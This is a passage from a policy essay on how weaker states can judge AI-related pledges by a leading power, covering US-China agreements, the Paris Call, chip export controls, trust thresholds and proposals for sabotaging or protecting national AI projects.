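The two countries had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research institute, describes this as a clear red line. But the promise required no sacrifice, since neither country had been about to hand its weapons over to AI, as Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explains in The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Both will probably keep the promise because neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war, so keeping it is little evidence of how either would treat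 a weaker state.

In September 2026 Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government published its own text. The two texts, both printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

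At an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024, American officials wanted to discuss the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials wanted to discuss American export controls. Officials had called the meeting the first of several, but no more took place, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). The incident channel has better prospects than the talks, because both governments would suffer if one mistook the other's accident for an attack.

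### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories. The declaration stayed open to others, and a later list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

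The declaration therefore places no obligation on the two governments most likely to lead in AI. It does cover some of the leading American developers, which promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to build ways of shutting the models down. They also promise to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, so a company could refuse a test and still claim to have kept its word. Stanciuc adds that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

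A small country can still gain from signing the declaration. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to put testing tools in a public repository. Sierra Leone could use these to learn about models it could not afford to test alone, without giving up any means of defence. But the declaration deals with accidents, misuse and loss of control over AI systems. It does not restrict what a government may do to another country with a system that works as intended.

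### A supplier's limits on the American military

A company that signs such a declaration cannot commit its government. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked the US government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. According to a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear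 the case.

The government may have refused because it thinks elected officials, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that it plans to use AI aggressively, but stronger evidence about which restraints it would accept. A government that regards an American company's influence over the models it supplies as a security risk will probably object even more to chips that a foreign government can disable, or to AI systems trained to refuse orders that break a treaty.

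The case also shows that a supplier's limits may not protect a foreign state. Anthropic's condition on surveillance covered only Americans. Anthropic could go to court over the designation, but a foreign government that had counted on the limits would have had no contract to enforce.

### Access to chips

American policy on selling AI chips to China changed direction within six months. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that the United States had eased its export controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, by the time Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. It adds that China had by then suspended its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips again. The new limits also covered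 overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, AsiaOne reports.

The United States withdrew only some access. Bessent said that China could still buy the H200 under licence. The United States had not signed a treaty guaranteeing access, so it did not have to give notice before tightening the rules. A third country that hosts the data centres may lose business because of a decision it had no part in.

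Bessent also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were many years behind. He had an interest in playing down the value of the chips the United States was selling, but a country that doubts its access will last would likely order few of them.

| Pledge or policy | Form | Who can drop it | Likely cost of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
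| Human involvement in military decisions | A minister's account of a conversation | Either president, without saying so | Small, because no text defines a breach |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Statements by both governments | Either president, possibly in secret | A greater risk of accidental war |
| AI talks and incident channel | Separate published texts | Either government, by not attending or not answering | Slower warning of accidents |
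| Paris Call | Signed political declaration | Any government or company that signed | Criticism, mainly from other signatories |
| Sale of H200 chips to China | American export licences | The US executive branch | Lost sales and possible Chinese retaliation |

The losses in the last column are largest where dropping the pledge would harm the state that dropped it. Weaker states can impose almost none of these losses.

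### How likely must compliance be?

As in the trust game, a weaker state can gain by relying on a pledge that is likely, but not certain, to be kept. Suppose relying on the pledge is worth 10 if the leader keeps it and −40 if the leader breaks it, while refusing is worth 0. If the probability that the leader keeps the pledge is *p*, relying on it is worth 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) on average, or 50*p* − 40. Relying is therefore better than refusing only when *p* is above 80 percent.

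More generally, suppose that relying on the pledge is worth *K* to the weaker state if the leader keeps it and *B* if the leader breaks it, and that refusing is worth *R*. The state should rely on the pledge when *p*, the probability that the leader keeps it, is at least (*R* − *B*)/(*K* − *B*).

| Situation | Pledge kept | Pledge broken | Refusal | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
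| No collateral, refusal costs nothing | 10 | −40 | 0 | 80% |
| Collateral reduces the loss | 10 | −10 | 0 | 50% |
| Refusal is costly | 10 | −40 | −20 | 40% |
| Collateral, and refusal is costly | 10 | −10 | −20 | None |

A state that would lose 20 by refusing can rationally rely on a leader it thinks is more likely than not to cheat. In the last row, the state should accept even if it is certain the leader will break the pledge, because it would lose less if betrayed than if it refused.

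The leader can get a weaker state to accept its pledge by making the pledge more reliable, which may be difficult, or by making refusal more harmful, for instance by threatening to withhold chips. Suppose the leader has a 50 percent chance of complying, and accepting the pledge gives the weaker state an average result of −15. If refusing gives 0, the state refuses. If the leader's threat lowers the result of refusing to −20, the state accepts because −15 is the better result, but it is worse off than before the threat.

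A state can also rely on a pledge in part. It might use the leader's AI systems in its hospitals but keep trained staff and a backup system there, and use other software in its army. Suppose this is worth 6 if the leader keeps its word and −4 if it does not. Partial reliance is then better than refusing if the chance of compliance is above 40 percent. The state should now compare full reliance with partial reliance as well as with refusal, and on the original numbers, full reliance is the best choice only above 90 percent.

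Nobody can measure precisely how likely the leader is to keep its pledge, but a state can use the thresholds to decide how much evidence to demand. A reasonable record of restraint might be enough for a decision that requires a 40 percent chance that the pledge will be kept. If the decision requires a 90 percent chance, the state should look for a penalty that the leader's next government could not cancel.

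### A rival, an ally and a small state

The same pledge can be worth accepting for one state and reckless for another. The values below are invented, but they reflect how much the situations of the three kinds of weaker state differ.

| Weaker state | Pledge kept | Pledge broken | Refusal | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed rival, asked to shelve its own advanced AI | 10 | −100 | −5 | 86% |
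| Dependent ally, asked to run its ministries on the leader's AI | 10 | −40 | −20 | 40% |
| Small state, unable to protect itself in any case | 10 | −40 | −35 | 10% |

A nuclear-armed rival has the most to lose by relying on the leader, because it can still protect itself if it refuses. How much it would lose depends on whether an AI lead could be decisive, which is disputed. American officials have spoken as if it could be. If China were to pull away in AI, Bessent said in September 2026, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Trump has used similar warnings against people who want to restrict data centres, so some of this may be domestic politics. But if American leaders even partly believe this about China, Chinese leaders could reasonably believe it about the United States.

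In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that Chinese progress in AI is not an existential threat to the United States, which has nuclear weapons to protect it, and that a gap would matter only if it grew large enough to undermine American security. The same argument should reassure China about an American lead, and it may already do so. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual competition and do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. A rival that takes this view does not need to rely on a promise for its security. It can accept pledges that leave its own forces and AI projects intact, such as an incident channel, and refuse those that do not.

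A dependent ally would lose more by refusing, because it might have to manage with worse AI and might also damage the alliance that protects it. In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. The stated aim, protection from China, does not restrain the United States. An ally may sensibly join even if it doubts that American governments will always treat it well, but it should keep track of which services it could no longer run if the United States withdrew its systems.

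A small state may not avoid much harm by refusing the leader's AI. If the leader could break into its networks either way, relying on the pledge adds only a little to its exposure, and even a small chance of compliance makes relying worthwhile. This reasoning fails when acceptance gives the leader something new, such as control of a power grid that previously ran offline. A broken pledge would then do far more harm than refusal, and the state would need a higher chance of compliance, closer to what a rival would need.

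### Building AI alone or with others

A state that can build its own AI loses less if it refuses the leader's pledge, and less if it accepts and the leader breaks it. Few states can afford to match the leading companies. Lonergan and Jensen report that in 2025 Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion, more than most countries spend on national security. It is cheaper to run models whose developers publish the weights. The developer cannot take back a downloaded copy, but it can stop publishing new models, and the state still needs chips to run the ones it has.

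Several weaker states together have something the leader needs. According to CSIS, the United States cannot easily bring home the expertise in making advanced chips held by companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. China controls 98 percent of the world's supply of gallium and processes 90 percent of rare earths. It recently imposed export controls on critical minerals during a trade dispute with the United States and then relaxed them, which suggests that suppliers can use their control of supply to bargain without cutting off trade permanently.

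If the chip-making countries agreed to stop supplying a leader that broke its pledge, they would create the kind of penalty that weaker states usually lack. The penalty would work slowly, because the chips the leader already had would keep running. It would also depend on each country accepting lost sales, and the leader could offer any of them a better deal to stay out of the agreement.

Suppose five suppliers have each promised to join an embargo, and at least four must join for it to hurt the leader enough. If each has an 80 percent chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that at least four do is 74 percent. The suppliers therefore have a commitment problem too. A single irreplaceable and determined supplier would avoid this problem, but the leader would then have to pressure only one country.

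### Bargaining before deployment

Weaker states can ask for better terms before their ministries adopt the leader's AI systems than afterwards, when their civil servants depend on those systems and it is harder to refuse.

China kept some bargaining power when it eased its controls on rare earths in return for easier access to American chips. It suspended the controls until a fixed date rather than abolishing them, so it still had the legal means to respond when the United States tightened its rules again. A weaker state could likewise approve the leader's AI systems for two years at a time and renew only if the leader had kept its pledge. This protects the weaker state only while it can still work without those systems, so it would need to practise doing so before each renewal.

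Collateral is also easiest to obtain at this stage. An ally could ask the leader to keep chips on the ally's territory as a deposit, or to provide a copy of the model that the leader could not switch off remotely. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the United States would resist depositing chips, at least for military systems. A copy of the model for hospitals and schools may be easier to grant, because it would not interfere with the leader's own use of AI.

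Inspections of listed facilities could be part of the same bargain. They would help an ally or a small state most if the leader shared the results before that state decided whether to renew.

### The threat of sabotage

A weaker state that trusts no promise from the leader could threaten to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state whose rival was close to superintelligence would fear for its survival whether or not the rival kept control of the system, and would therefore disable the project first. Its options would range from secretly sabotaging a model's training to physically damaging data centres. If every major power expected this response, none would dare to race for a monopoly.

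A rival would carry out sabotage while it can still act, whereas a penalty for breaking a pledge would come too late. Sabotage also doesn't require the rival to trust the leader's intentions or next government.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the threat of a strike would be credible. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither could rely on its intelligence about the other's progress, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. The threat might also encourage a state to hurry, because it could block the strike if it reached superintelligence first. In their view, the two sides would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and one might attack because of a misunderstanding.

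The first objection is stronger against bombing than against covert sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without an air strike. But Iran replaced them and continued its programme. A saboteur would have to stop every serious project, and keep stopping them. A saboteur with a 70 percent chance of stopping each of three independent projects would have only a 34 percent chance of stopping all three.

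The threat of sabotage also hinders inspection. A leader that declares its data centres to an international body gives its rivals a list of targets. If it fears attack, it will hide and scatter its computing, and weaker states will then find it harder to check any pledge of restraint. A rival that wants to learn about the leader's projects may therefore have to stop threatening them.

Most countries would gain little from threatening to sabotage the leader's data centres. An ally that did so would endanger its alliance, and a small state would invite retaliation it could not survive. These countries might benefit if a large rival's threat kept the leader from becoming dominant, but they would also suffer from any war that followed.

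### Mutual pledges not to attack AI projects

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would each formally commit not to attack the other's AI projects to slow its progress. The United States could make this commitment official doctrine and be open about the forces that might carry out such an attack. It would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others did not conclude it meant to subjugate them. Mazarr does not expect promises to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little, but he sees them as a basis for further steps, such as working together to keep terrorists from making biological weapons with AI.

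Mazarr also objects that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang misread the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, and it did not depend on constant threats of a first strike. He therefore wants each side to make its AI industry and society hard to disable by dispersing data centres, defending networks and preparing to operate with damaged systems. He also wants each side to gather close intelligence on the other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

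A pledge not to attack AI projects requires less trust than a pledge to disarm. A state that agrees not to attack keeps its saboteurs and its own AI, so if the other side broke the pledge, the state would not be much worse off than with no agreement. But the pledge favours the leader, which has less need to attack a project that is already behind, while the weaker side gives up what may be its last way of stopping a decisive lead.

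Whether China should accept the pledge depends on whether Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If he is, no single moment will give either side absolute control, and a state that keeps its sabotage capability can withdraw from the pledge when it sees trouble coming. He allows that a single sharp threshold could change this. METR found rapid growth in AI systems' time horizons, which makes a slow transition less certain, though time horizons don't measure national power. A rival that expected a sudden jump would be unwise to trade the threat of sabotage for a promise the leader could revoke afterward.

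Mazarr wrote his proposal for two great powers, and a small state cannot match them in AI, but it can still adopt the part about resilience. Offline backups, better network security and staff who can work without AI all reduce what it would lose if the leader broke its pledge, and none of them requires the leader's consent. If they cut the loss in the original example from 40 to 20, the chance of compliance the state needs before relying on the pledge falls from 80 to 67 percent.
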